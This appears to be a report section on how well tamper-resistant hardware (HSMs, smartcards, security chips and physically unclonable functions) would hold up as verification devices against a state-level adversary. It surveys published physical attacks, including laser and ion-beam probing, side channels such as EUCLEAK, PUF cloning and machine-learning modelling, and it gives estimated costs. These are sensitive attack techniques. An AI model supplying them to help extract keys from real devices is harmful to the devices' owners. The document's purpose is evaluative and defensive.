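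From there they could extract every key, make the keys it generated in future predictable, and install a backdoor that remained after a full update. A backdoor that persists this way is particularly bad for a verifier, because updating the firmware is the obvious way to repair a compromised device remotely.

Ledger didn't name the product, but CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019), a memo from the EU institutions' computer security team, identifies it as the SafeNet ProtectServer PSI-E2/PSE2. Its maker, Gemalto, confirmed this and issued a fix. CERT-EU concluded that validation to a well-known standard doesn't guarantee security, and warned that modules already in service could plausibly contain similar backdoors. Campana and Bédrune assumed full control of the host, which a prover normally has.

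### Why buyers and laboratories don't ask for more

Drimer and colleagues blame much of the PIN terminal failure on the market for evaluations. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, so it will naturally prefer one that is cheap and lenient. Visa or a government agency approves the laboratories, but as of 2008 the agencies appeared never to have withdrawn an approval, for fear of undermining confidence in the system. Drimer and colleagues also doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could meet the requirements, so the laboratories may have had an impossible job.

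Buyers often have little reason to demand better tamper resistance. Anderson and colleagues point out that an owner that guards its own HSM, as a bank does, may be able to use cheaper hardware, though this doesn't hold when the owner is the attacker.

Shops bought PIN terminals from a list that the banks had approved, while cardholders risked losing money. When customers complained, banks routinely accused them of negligence or even complicity. Change could come quickly when fraud hurt the buyer directly. After a 2006 fraud involving tampered terminals, Shell withdrew them from its UK fuel stations, and the supplier sold its terminal business. By 2008, however, two manufacturers appeared to control most of the terminal market, and many banks offered merchants only one make.

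Independent testing could make up for some of this, but little is done. More than 200 types of PIN terminal had been on sale in Europe before Drimer and colleagues published what they describe as the first open evaluation. Ledger similarly complains that outside researchers seldom get to examine HSMs, because the devices are expensive and kept in secure rooms. Demand for stronger hardware may be growing. In *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, the manufacturer Utimaco now promotes Level 4 modules for places "once considered too hostile for cryptographic devices", though an advertisement is weak evidence of what customers buy.

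Drimer and colleagues proposed paying outsiders $10,000 or $100,000 for each vulnerability they find, depending on the level of the evaluation. The bodies that license the laboratories would pay these rewards, so they would lose money when testing was careless. The paper also suggested evaluation by a "hostile laboratory", one that wants the product to fail. Rival governments could arrange this more easily than cardholders can, since each has capable laboratories. But the prover's laboratory would have a strong incentive to conceal a flaw it could use.

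## Security chips under probing and fault injection

If an attacker gets through an enclosure without triggering its alarm, the keys are only as safe as the chip that holds them. Bank cards, phone SIMs and passports also use security chips, but without an enclosure. There are billions of these chips, compared with tens of thousands of HSMs, so many more people have had the chance to attack them.

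A chip on its own has two disadvantages compared with a good enclosure. A smartcard has no battery, so it can't react to anything while it is unplugged. It is also cheap, so an attacker can afford to ruin many while practising.

### Pay-TV cards

In 1986 a smartcard salesman told Anderson, who then worked for a bank, that the cards must be secure because the machinery to make them cost $20 million. According to *Tamper Resistance*, industry executives later admitted that no customer had been willing to pay for serious security until about 1995. Satellite television changed this because subscribers' cards often shared one secret key, and a pirate who extracted it from a single card could sell any number of forgeries. Demand for forgeries was strong, partly because the UK satellite broadcasts of *Star Trek* were encrypted from 1993 and viewers in some countries had no legal way to watch them.

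The operators soon fixed the easiest flaws, and pirates turned to probing. The early chips had little protection beyond their small size, a thin layer of glass and some epoxy. A pirate could use a microscope and fine needles, which the semiconductor industry sold second-hand, to record the data passing between the processor and its memory.

The operators responded by giving each card several keys or algorithms and using only one set at a time. When forged cards appeared, the operators broadcast a command that switched the legitimate cards to a new set. The pirates' customers then lost service until someone repeated the attack. Oliver Kömmerling defeated this defence by making a card's processor run through its whole memory in order, including the keys it had not yet used.

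Next, the operators moved the cryptography into special circuits, so that pirates would have to reconstruct hardware and not just copy software. The first version put these circuits on a second chip inside the card, and pirates tapped the wire between the two chips. Later versions put everything on one chip. An analyst can trace a few thousand gates (the basic logic circuits) by hand from photographs, but larger circuits require electron microscopes and image-processing software. By the late 1990s some pirates were paying commercial laboratories to do this. These laboratories usually looked for patent infringements, and many were in Canada, where copying pay-TV cards was legal until 2002.

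### Shields and ion beams

In 1995 the chipmaker STM added a shield, a sensor line that zig-zags across the top metal layer of the chip. If the line is broken or shorted, the chip overwrites its keys. The shield works like the mesh around an HSM, except that it only works when the chip has power. An attacker can cut the line while the chip is off, as long as the line is intact again when the chip starts up.

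Attackers can modify a security chip with a focused ion beam workstation. It resembles an electron microscope, but it can also cut into a chip and lay down new conductors or insulators with a precision of a few tens of nanometres. *Tamper Resistance* describes attacking an unpowered shield with one as straightforward. Many university laboratories have these machines for other purposes and rent them out for about $100 an hour.

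Shields still made attacks much more expensive. Chipmakers added more sensor lines and ran real signals through them, so an attacker had to repair every line they cut. Some chips also have coatings of silicon carbide or boron nitride, which force the attacker to work slowly. But the tools also improved. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) concludes that shielding can't adequately protect against sophisticated attackers with advanced ion beams, which can cut holes narrow enough to fit between the shield's wires.

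Christopher Tarnovsky, who had worked on pay-TV cards, presented an attack on a shielded Infineon chip at the Black Hat security conference in early 2010. Many computers used chips of this type as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores keys and helps check the software that a computer starts. After about six months of work, Tarnovsky got past the shield and read the chip's data with needles. Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, but that the skill required made it unlikely to affect many users.

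### From needles to light

As wires shrank, needles became harder to use. In 2002 Skorobogatov and Anderson reported that a photographic flashgun mounted on a microscope could cause faults in selected transistors. Replacing the flashgun with a laser let them target single transistors and, for example, disable a microcontroller's memory read protection. Later that year, Skorobogatov used a laser on the same cheap microscope to read memory directly. Both attacks were semi-invasive, since they left the circuit itself intact.

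By 2007 it had become difficult to induce faults by shining light on the front of a chip. Chips typically had seven layers of metal wiring, which blocked the light, and designers had begun to scatter the logic so that an attacker couldn't tell where to aim. Researchers therefore attacked from the back, where there is no wiring to block the laser and infrared light can pass through the silicon. *Tamper Resistance* reports that light can still induce faults in chips with 28-nanometre features, and that evaluation laboratories now routinely test for such attacks.

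Some security chips nevertheless had no protection against lasers. One was the Microchip ATECC508A, which stored the private key in a bitcoin wallet and had a metal shield, voltage sensors and an internal clock. Hériveaux described a laser attack on it in 2020 in *Black-box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory*. The wallet's maker moved to the next model, the ATECC608A. *Defeating A Secure Element With Multiple Laser Fault Injections* reports that the new chip's circuit looked exactly the same as the old one's. Microchip may have changed only the built-in software, which is much cheaper than redesigning the circuit but can't repair a hardware flaw.

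Chips also emit a little light, because transistors give off photons when they switch. In 2008 Julie Ferrigno and Martin Hlavac used this light to read AES keys from an outdated microcontroller. Their photon detector was expensive, and they doubted the method would work on much smaller circuits. A year later Skorobogatov did nearly the same to a modern chip, the Actel ProASIC3, with a detector sold to amateur astronomers. He then refined the method until the key was clearly readable.

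The ProASIC3 result is especially informative because the chip's designers took security seriously. Anderson had advised Actel on the design in 2001, and the chip included countermeasures against all the attacks they knew of. Reading it with needles and ion beams would have been tedious, but the method that succeeded was first published seven years after that advice. A verification device would probably stay in service for years too, so its designers would also have to defend against methods not yet published.

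### Reading the memory directly

Many chips store their programs and keys in flash memory or EEPROM, where each bit is the presence or absence of a few hundred electrons. For a long time, the only practical way to read these bits was through the chip's own circuits, which makers could protect. In 2016, Franck Courbon, Skorobogatov and Chris Woods read them with an electron microscope, as Weingart had predicted in 2000 that someone would. The microscope had seemed much too crude because its beam contains billions of electrons. According to *Tamper Resistance*, their method can read the 256K of memory in a typical smartcard with perhaps half a dozen wrong bits. An attacker may still have to work out how the chip encrypts its memory.

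The method was soon used for a patients' group that needed the keys from an insulin pump's chip, because some people with diabetes wanted to control their own pumps. *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) describes reading the chip's memory with an electron microscope and improving the images with help from an industrial collaborator. Wiring up the chip's internal connections with an ion beam would have been possible but "quite a challenging task".

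An attacker can sometimes bypass a chip's protection without reading its key. In March 2016 the FBI was demanding Apple's help to unlock an iPhone 5c, whose main chip contains an encryption key burned into tiny fuses. Reading the fuses might have been possible but would have destroyed the chip. By August, Skorobogatov had a way to guess the PIN without reading the key. The phone stored its data in a separate memory chip, and restoring an earlier copy of that data let the guessing continue past the usual limit. A verification device's secure chip therefore can't rely on counters or records stored outside it unless it can detect when somebody has restored an old copy.

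### EUCLEAK

Side-channel attacks need much less contact with the chip. In 1998 Paul Kocher announced a method for extracting keys from a chip's power consumption, and every smartcard on the market turned out to be highly vulnerable. Developing countermeasures delayed the industry for a couple of years. Evaluation laboratories now look hard for such leaks, but they missed one for 14 years before it was discovered in 2024.

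Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, attacked the YubiKey 5Ci, a small USB device that people use to log in to online accounts. It contains an Infineon security chip and proves its identity by signing messages with ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme. For each signature the chip picks a fresh random number *k*. If *h* is a digest of the message, *d* the private key and *N* a public constant, the signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, where

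*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*.

Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange this to get the private key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*.

The chip has to keep *k* secret while it calculates the inverse, *k*⁻¹. Infineon's software disguised *k* by multiplying it by a random number, but this number was too small. Steps of the calculation also took different amounts of time depending on the values involved, and these differences were visible in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Roche worked out the details on a Feitian smartcard, which contained a similar chip and let him load keys he chose.

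An attacker needs a few minutes with the device, then about 24 hours of computing, which Roche thinks better engineering could cut to less than an hour. Opening the YubiKey's plastic case also takes only minutes, but hiding the damage would take more work. The equipment cost about €10,000, plus about €30,000 for the oscilloscope Roche used on the YubiKey, though he is confident a cheaper one would have been enough. The research took two years, with long breaks, and Roche gave up on it at one point.

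The flawed software had passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the top two levels of resistance to attack. Roche extracted keys from the Feitian card and the YubiKey, and saw the same leak in two newer Infineon products, one of them a TPM. He concluded that every Infineon security chip using the company's cryptographic software was probably vulnerable. Kondziela (2025) recounts in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that by late 2024 someone had asked the security consultancy NCC Group to duplicate the attack.

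Infineon confirmed in July 2024, about three months after Roche contacted it, that it had a working patch. It offered him a patched chip to examine, but he declined because he couldn't check the fix properly without the source code. NinjaLab, Roche's company, said that as far as it knew, the patch had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Most chips already in use can't receive the patch.

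Yubico switched new devices to its own cryptographic software but didn't offer to replace old ones. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rates the problem as moderate, since owners can protect themselves by keeping hold of their devices and cancelling any they lose. This advice is reasonable for a login device, but a verifier couldn't follow it.

According to the same advisory, an attacker could recover a YubiKey's attestation key and use it to create a fraudulent YubiKey that passes as genuine. The flaw also affected the YubiHSM 2, the company's small HSM, but an attacker would need permission to use its signing functions.

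### The RP2350 challenge

Most chipmakers don't discuss their products' weaknesses, but Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers, invited people to attack its RP2350 microcontroller. The chip, released in August 2024, costs about a dollar. It is meant to run only software that its owner has signed and has detectors for voltage glitches. The company hid a secret in the chip's permanent memory and offered $10,000 to the first person to extract it within a month. Nobody did, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

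In *Security through transparency*, Raspberry Pi announced four successful entries in January 2025 and said it would pay the full $20,000 for each. It also described a fifth attack by Hextree, a company it had hired to evaluate the chip. All five attacks need physical access. The security company IOActive submitted the most invasive entry, which reads the memory with an ion beam. Raspberry Pi released a revised chip, the A4, in July 2025.

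| Finder | Class of equipment | Result | Fixed in A4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Power-supply interruption | Read the secret through the debugging functions | Yes |
| Marius Muench | Voltage glitch | Ran unsigned software | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser | Ran unsigned software | Yes |
| IOActive | Focused ion beam | Read stored bits in pairs | No |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | Got past a lock on the memory | Yes |

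Muench needed several months and hit many dead ends. Courdesses built his own laser system on a limited budget, using a 3D-printable microscope stage, according to Hackaday's *All the Attacks on the RP2350* (2025). The laser did not trigger the glitch detectors. Raspberry Pi admitted that it had overestimated its detectors and the cost and complexity of laser attacks. The finders later described their work together in *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues).

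IOActive's attack has implications for other chips, because the memory is a standard Synopsys design. It stores each bit by permanently altering a microscopic element called an antifuse. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues reject manufacturers' long-standing claim that antifuses are much harder to read than other memory. Their basic method can't distinguish between the two bits in a pair, so owners can hide a key by storing each bit next to its opposite, but IOActive thinks this protection is incomplete.

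IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the attack and one to two days for each further chip. The company sees little additional risk for products in which every device has its own secret, since each extraction gives the attacker only one key, but one key may be all a prover wants. A verifier's better protection is that such attacks sometimes destroy the chip. IOActive expects an attacker to obtain several samples for this reason, but only one chip holds a given device's key, and if the prover destroys it, the device can no longer sign reports.

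In July 2025 Raspberry Pi offered another $20,000, this time for a practical side-channel attack on the A4 revision's AES software. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reports that there was no winner after almost six months. The company then made the target easier by switching off one of its defences, and eventually extended the deadline to October 31, 2026. The initial lack of a winner is mildly encouraging, but $20,000 is not much for months of expert work.

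*Shoot on (Core)Sight* (November 2026) describes another attack on the RP2350, which uses a laser and the chip's own light emissions to turn its secure debugging functions back on. The attacks on this chip show how much independent attackers can find in a few months when the maker publishes its design and pays for results. They shouldn't be read as evidence about the best smartcards, which have more defences than a one-dollar microcontroller.

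### What an attack costs

Anderson assessed smartcard security in each edition of his textbook. In 2001 he knew of nothing that could make a smartcard "resistant to penetration by a skilled and determined attacker". By 2007 pay-TV companies and banks had improved the defences, and he thought an attacker might face a year's delay and costs of over $1 million, with no certainty of success. In 2019 he wrote that attackers were starting to catch up, and he expected the cost of cloning a smartcard to fall to tens of thousands of dollars, and perhaps to thousands.

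Chinese companies charged 30 cents a gate to reconstruct a chip's circuit. A typical smartcard has about 100,000 gates, so an attacker could buy a working simulation of the whole chip for $30,000 and study it for weaknesses. For each additional card of the same type, the attacker would only have to pay for reading its memory.

| Date | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | *Tamper Resistance* | Over $1 million and up to a year's delay to attack a smartcard |
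| 2017 | *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* | Ion-beam hire from $50 (no unit given) |
| 2019 | *Tamper Resistance* | Ion-beam hire at about $100 an hour |
| 2019 | *Tamper Resistance* | Circuit reconstruction at 30 cents a gate |
| 2024 | Roche | About €10,000 for side-channel equipment |
| 2025 | IOActive | Several hundred thousand dollars to buy an ion beam, plus tens of thousands a year to run it |

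These figures cover different things, so they don't form a single price trend. The clearest change since 2019 is in lasers, which an individual can now build at home. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) still puts the cost of injecting faults with an ion beam at over $100,000, and describes lasers as cheaper and more practical. Renting an ion beam to read memory is affordable, however. Two 40-hour weeks at $100 an hour would cost $8,000, before wages and other equipment.

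Nobody has directly tested Anderson's forecast for smartcards. EUCLEAK was cheap because of a software mistake, and an attacker can't count on finding one. Labour also costs far more than equipment in most of these cases, and *Tamper Resistance* identifies skilled reverse engineers as the scarce resource. States can hire them. An operation at level OC4 on RAND's scale could afford even the 2007 estimate.

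### Do smaller transistors and larger chips help?

Small features make probes and lasers harder to aim. A probe needle can't easily land on a very fine wire, and a laser spot about a micrometre wide covers many modern transistors at once. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* explains that a coarse search can miss small sensitive areas, and that too strong a pulse may disturb several circuits or leave the chip unresponsive.

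Size helps protect a chip by making it expensive to understand. *Hardware Security Evaluation of MAX 10 FPGA* (2019) examined a programmable chip with 55-nanometre features and counted about 60,000 gates in just the area that controls testing and debugging. At 30 cents a gate, reconstructing that area would cost $18,000, and reconstructing a billion gates would cost $300 million. Sony used this protection in the PlayStation 2 by hiding the circuit that recognises genuine accessories inside the console's large graphics chip. Makers of unofficial accessories needed several years and millions of dollars to catch up.

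Attackers rarely have to understand the whole chip. Memory is easy to recognise even when the logic around it is not, and the MAX 10's flash cells were large enough to see with an ordinary optical microscope. Light emissions can show which part of a chip is doing the cryptography. *CRESS* (2026) uses as a case study an attack by Courbon and colleagues, who took one chip apart to find the important circuits and then aimed a laser at a second chip. This made the attack several hundred times faster. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) describes an attempt to automate such work on complex chips.

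Smaller chip features do little to protect against side channels. The Infineon chips that Roche lists range from 90 down to 28 nanometres, and the same software flaw affected all of them. Large chips can be even more vulnerable to side channels. *Tamper Resistance* suggests that their makers may have left out good defences against power analysis to avoid paying patent royalties. As memory features shrink, they also seem to retain data for longer after the power goes off, which makes zeroization less reliable.

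Security chips don't use the smallest transistors. In 2019 most had features of around 100 nanometres, while makers of chip-testing equipment were aiming to support 9 nanometres. According to Roche, 40 nanometres was the most common size for smartcards by 2024. IOActive read the antifuses on a 40-nanometre chip.

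## Keys derived from silicon variation

Flash memory, EEPROM and antifuses hold a key while the power is off, so an attacker can open the chip and try to read the key. A chip with a physically unclonable function (PUF) can measure tiny random differences between its transistors each time it starts and derive the key from them, so it doesn't have to store the key.

*Tamper Resistance* traces the idea to banknotes. In the 1980s the US Federal Reserve asked Sandia National Laboratories for paper that nobody could forge. Sandia proposed adding chopped optical fibre to the pulp, so that each note would have its own speckle pattern. In 2002 Blaise Gassend and colleagues suggested using variation in silicon instead. During the 2010s physically unclonable functions (PUFs) appeared in many cheap chips and in field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits the customer configures.

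### From start-up values to a key

The most commonly available PUFs use SRAM, according to *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* (2025). Nearly every digital chip already contains SRAM. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues explain in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* that each cell is a loop of two small circuits that is stable in only two states, 0 and 1. When the power comes on, slight differences between the transistors push the cell into one of these states. A cell with a large mismatch starts in the same state almost every time, while a well-balanced one may start in either. The overall pattern therefore differs from chip to chip, and also varies slightly each time the same chip starts.

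A cryptographic key has to be exactly the same each time, so the chip needs error correction. During enrolment, usually at the factory, the chip reads its cells and calculates helper data, which it can store without encryption. Later it combines a new reading with the helper data to rebuild the key.

One common approach is the code-offset method. In an invented example with 15 cells and the three-bit key 101, the chip repeats each key bit five times, and the helper data has a 1 wherever a repeated bit differs from the corresponding cell's value.

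| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells at enrolment | 10110 | 01001 | 11010 |
| Key bit, repeated | 11111 | 00000 | 11111 |
| Helper data | 01001 | 01001 | 00101 |
| Cells at a later start | 10010 | 01001 | 11110 |
| Later reading, with bits flipped where the helper data has a 1 | 11011 | 00000 | 11011 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two cells changed between the readings, but the majority in each group still gives 101. Three changes in one group would produce the wrong key. Real products need much longer keys. wolfSSL's *wolfPUF SRAM-Based Device-Unique Key Generation* describes software that rebuilds a 256-bit key this way, correcting errors when necessary, and leaves only non-secret data on the device.

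Helper data is harmless only if the cells are equally likely to start at 0 or 1. In group 1, an attacker can tell from the helper data that the cells read either 01001 or the opposite, 10110. If 70% of cells on this type of chip start at 1, the second pattern is more likely because it has more 1s, and the attacker can guess that the key bit is 1 with 70% confidence. *PUF for the Commons* (2023) points out that designers should keep helper data short to limit such leaks, but that biased cells may require more of it.

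The calculation that rebuilds the key can also leak it. *Physical and Mechatronic Security, Technologies and Future Trends for Vehicular Environment* (2018) reports that attackers have extracted PUF-derived keys through power analysis of this step.

### What this gains

While the chip is off, its memory contains no key. Someone who reads its flash with an electron microscope will find the helper data, but still needs the start-up pattern. wolfSSL also considers cheaper attacks, such as copying a key from flash through a debugging port the maker left exposed. A separate security chip would also prevent this copying, but it adds cost and another supplier.

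A verification device could also derive its private signing key from a PUF and export only the matching public key for the verifier to certify. The private key would never leave the hardware, as with IBM's 4765.

The private key still has to appear inside the running chip whenever it signs a report. Anderson writes that a PUF may at least force an attacker to probe the key as it moves around the chip. Software, usually the code that starts the chip, also has to read the PUF, and makers often leave this code accessible to parts of the supply chain for repairs and upgrades. Anderson therefore finds it hard to see what extra protection a PUF would give. He adds that PUFs depend on variation that chip factories try to eliminate, so a change in the production process can suddenly make a design insecure.

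Zeroization is also harder than in a battery-backed HSM. An SRAM PUF's key comes from the transistors, so the chip can rebuild it at the next start unless the alarm has permanently disabled something needed to do so. Erasing the helper data isn't a reliable substitute, because that data isn't secret and someone may have kept a copy.

### Cloning and reading SRAM PUFs

Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) made a physical clone of an SRAM PUF, which made the term "unclonable" hard to defend. They attacked their own test implementation on an Atmel ATmega328P, a common microcontroller. They read the first chip's start-up pattern from the light its circuits emitted, then used a focused ion beam to disconnect selected transistors in a second chip. The second chip produced the same response as the first, and its memory still worked normally.

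A prover that only wanted to forge signatures could read the pattern instead of making a physical clone, since anyone with the pattern and the helper data can calculate the key. Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues (2013), in *Invasive PUF Analysis*, made this reading much faster. Using a laser on the back of the chip, they recovered about 500 bytes of SRAM from the ATmega328P in a single scan, and about 900 bytes from a newer Atmel chip with features half the size. They could also read registers, the small stores that hold data while a processor works on it. This matters because other types of PUF put their output in registers.

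For both attacks, the attacker must have the chip and laboratory equipment that the semiconductor industry uses to find faults. Both experiments used general-purpose microcontrollers, which have fewer defences than a security chip. NXP and Microsemi had started selling products with SRAM PUFs by then, but these experiments did not break those products.

### Reading the key in a running FPGA

FPGA makers believed that PUFs would make keys safer from attacks through the back of the chip, since there would be no permanently stored key to read. Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues tested this in *No Place to Hide* (2016), using their own implementation of PUF key generation on an FPGA with 60-nanometre features. They read the key optically while the chip was producing it, using a type of laser system that several companies sell for fault-finding. The attack assumes that the attacker already knows roughly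 where the key registers are on the chip.

Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues later used another laser method to read a key from a Xilinx FPGA, as described in *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*. They informed Xilinx in December 2017. They warned that the weakness was not specific to Xilinx, and that chips with SRAM PUFs were in principle exposed too.

A chip's own sensors may not detect such an attack. *Chypnosis* (2025) describes recovering secrets from SRAM and registers without triggering the chip's clock and voltage sensors. According to Ruhr University Bochum (2025), some of whose researchers took part, the attack worked on FPGA versions of OpenTitan, a security chip design, and bypassed the component that normally responds to threats. The team reported the problem to two FPGA makers, AMD (which now owns Xilinx) and Microchip, and tested a countermeasure. Although the target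 was not a PUF, the result applies to PUF-derived keys because the chip stores them in the same kinds of memory after rebuilding them.

### Strong PUFs and machine learning

An SRAM PUF is called "weak" because it provides only a small, fixed set of responses, typically enough for a key or two. A "strong" PUF accepts an enormous number of inputs, called challenges, and its response to each depends on the individual chip. A verifier could record a list of challenges and responses at enrolment, then check the device's identity by sending a challenge from the list. The device would need no conventional key, but the verifier would have to keep the list secret. Anderson notes that spies who stole SIM card keys from a manufacturer's files would have found such lists there too.

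The best-known strong design is the arbiter PUF. Two signals race through a series of stages, and each bit of the challenge determines whether their paths cross at that stage. A circuit at the end, the arbiter, outputs a bit that shows which signal arrived first. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, give the standard model of the response:

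*r* = sign(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

Each *w* is the difference in delay at one stage, which manufacturing fixes permanently. Each *x* is +1 or −1, and anyone who knows the challenge can calculate it. A 64-stage PUF accepts 2⁶⁴ challenges, but 64 delay differences determine all the responses. Every response an attacker sees narrows down the possible values of those differences, and ordinary machine learning can estimate them well enough to predict the remaining responses.

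Designers responded with the XOR arbiter PUF, which runs several of these races in parallel and combines their outputs into one bit, so that the attacker never sees the result of any individual race. This makes modelling harder, but Anderson cites work by Fatemeh Ganji, Shahin Tajik and Jean-Pierre Seifert showing that suitable machine learning can model these circuits too.

In 2014, Tajik, Dietz and colleagues showed in *Physical Characterization of Arbiter PUFs* that an attacker with physical access can measure the delays directly. Using an infrared microscope and light detectors costing about €30,000 in total, they timed the light from an arbiter PUF's final stage to within six picoseconds (trillionths of a second). They tested an eight-stage PUF they had built on an Altera programmable chip with 180-nanometre features. After measuring each stage's effect, they could predict the delays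 for other challenges. In one check, they predicted a difference of 195 picoseconds and measured 199.

The attack doesn't need the PUF's responses, and combining several chains does little to stop it. Tajik and colleagues compared the number of challenges required with published machine-learning attacks:

| Arbiter PUF | Machine learning | Optical measurement (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| One chain, 64 stages | 2,555 | 65 |
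| One chain, 128 stages | 18,050 | 129 |
| Nine combined chains, 64 stages | 200,000, plus power measurements | 585 |
| Nine combined chains, 128 stages | 500,000, plus power measurements | 1,161 |

The machine-learning models predicted 99% of responses for single chains and 95% for combined ones. Each optical measurement took about 12.5 seconds, because the chip had to repeat the same challenge millions of times to emit enough light. At that rate, the 130 measurements for both paths of a 64-stage PUF would take under half an hour, though preparing the chip first takes much longer.

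Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2015) write in *Laser Fault Attack on Physically Unclonable Functions* that machine learning has broken arbiter PUFs both in experiments and in theory. According to Anderson, their own attack used a laser to disable some chains in an XOR arbiter PUF to learn the others faster.

Newer designs have often been broken too. Fei and colleagues list the Interpose PUF, proposed in 2018 and broken in 2020, and a more complex "feed-forward" design, proposed in 2020 and broken in 2024. Good scores on statistical tests of randomness did not predict which designs would survive. Fei and colleagues therefore propose estimating how well an attacker could predict the next response from earlier ones, whatever learning method the attacker uses. This improves on waiting for someone to publish an attack, but it covers only prediction from responses, not physical measurement.

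*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends that designers also report how many responses an attacker needs, since two PUFs that end up equally predictable may take very different amounts of data to model. Limiting the number of queries can help against a remote attacker, but it is less reassuring when a prover has the device for years.

Not everyone who designs security hardware knows about these results. *High-Security Hardware Module with PUF and Hybrid Cryptography for Data Security* (Amael, Natan and Istiyanto, 2024) presents an HSM that relies on an arbiter PUF for authentication. It reproduces a table that lists resistance to machine learning as the arbiter PUF's main advantage, but the published attacks show the opposite.

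The system around a sound PUF can also expose its key. One recent scheme used a PUF key to scramble the weights of a small neural network so that stolen copies would be unusable. Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025) recovered the key in *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*.

### Are silicon PUFs worth having?

Designers have often credited PUFs with built-in protection against physical attack. *PUFs* (2012), a set of conference slides, lists this among their expected benefits, assuming that tampering with the circuit changes its fingerprint. *TREVERSE* (2018) argues that PUFs resist invasive attacks better than stored keys do, and that an attacker who takes the chip apart may destroy the PUF. Vendors now add other defences. Synopsys' *Industry's First Certified Automotive-Grade PUF* advertises protection against side channels and fault injection, and says the company's threat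 analysis ensured that attackers can't get the key.

The assumption that tampering changes an SRAM PUF's response has held up badly. Helfmeier and colleagues report that an attacker can remove as much as 99% of a chip's thickness without changing the response. They attribute this partly to customers' need for keys that stay the same in heat and cold, as in cars and bank cards. A circuit that is insensitive to its surroundings is also likely to be insensitive to tampering. They conclude that the PUF adds "only a layer of obfuscation" against an attacker who can probe inside the chip. *Feasibly clonable functions* (2013) similarly found that SRAM PUFs only "marginally improve security" over ordinary key storage. Immler says silicon PUFs without tamper evidence should be considered insecure against physical attack.

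Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about the attacker. Vendors mostly have in mind counterfeiters and thieves who would copy a key stored in flash, and a PUF is a cheap way to stop them. Immler and the Berlin researchers assume a well-equipped laboratory that can run the chip while examining it. A prover with a state's resources clearly has access to such a laboratory, so a verifier shouldn't rely much on a silicon PUF unless something else keeps the laboratory away from the chip.

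An ordinary enclosure can detect that it has been opened only while its alarm has power. A silicon physical unclonable function (PUF) preserves the key without a battery, but it can't detect whether someone opened the enclosure while the device was unplugged. Helfmeier and colleagues suggest making the key depend on the device's physical integrity, so that damage changes the key. PUFs built into the enclosure itself try to do this.

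## Newer enclosures: key-generating covers, radio sensing and moving meshes

In a key-generating enclosure, the cover or wrapping is the PUF. Each time the device starts, a circuit inside measures the enclosure, and software turns the measurements into a key that decrypts the device's other secrets. A hole changes the measurements, so the device should produce the wrong key and the secrets stay encrypted. An unplugged device holds no usable key, so it needs no battery to erase one.

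For a verifier in another country, this would remove some causes of module failure that don't involve tampering, such as a flat battery. The designs so far are research prototypes, though, and in one set of tests their developers repaired a drill hole well enough to keep most of the key intact.

### From coated chips to wrapped boards

The coating PUF, which Pim Tuyls and colleagues published in 2006, protects a single chip. The coating contains randomly arranged particles, and the chip derives a key from the coating's capacitance (its ability to store charge). Immler and colleagues object that the coating doesn't address attacks on a running chip and leaves the circuit board exposed. A manufacturer would also need a specially coated version of every chip it uses.

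The B-TREPID envelope (2018) wraps around the whole board. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes a sheet of 18.5 by 9 cm, about 0.3 mm thick, with two layers of fine copper tracks between copper shields. Conventional modules have a similar structure. For example, Utimaco's CryptoServer CSe has metal shells, a foil with a winding pattern of conductors, and epoxy, according to its security policy at sec-certs. The main difference is that B-TREPID measures tiny variations between its tracks as well as checking that they are intact.

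In 2019 Immler and colleagues, from Fraunhofer AISEC in Germany and DSO National Laboratories in Singapore, published a cover that uses the same principle. They made it with standard flexible circuit boards to avoid depending on a single specialist supplier, and measured 115 samples. They aimed for security comparable to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, one level below the IBM 4758.

*FORTRESS* (2021) combines the envelope and a small sensor chip in a design for a complete HSM. The design includes plans for shipping and for re-enrolment, which means measuring the enclosure again and setting up a new key. Re-enrolment is useful if the enclosure has aged, but it makes the enclosure's present condition the new reference, so two rival governments would first have to agree that nobody had damaged it.

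### How the cover produces a key

The 2019 cover has two layers of 16 tracks each, which cross to form 256 capacitors. Each capacitor consists of about 1,800 overlaps and has a capacitance of about 50 picofarads. Nearly all of that capacitance is the same on every cover, so it's useless for a key. The random part comes from slight irregularities in etching and similar processes, and is at most about 132 femtofarads (fF), or roughly a quarter of one percent of the total.

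The circuit isolates the random part by applying equal and opposite signals to two neighbouring capacitors. The currents through their shared capacitance cancel, leaving a current proportional to the difference between the two. Pairing the capacitors this way reduces the 256 capacitors to 128 usable values, or cells.

At start-up the device checks for cut or shorted tracks, measures the cells, rebuilds the key and decrypts its secrets. It keeps measuring while it runs, and sudden or large changes trigger zeroization.

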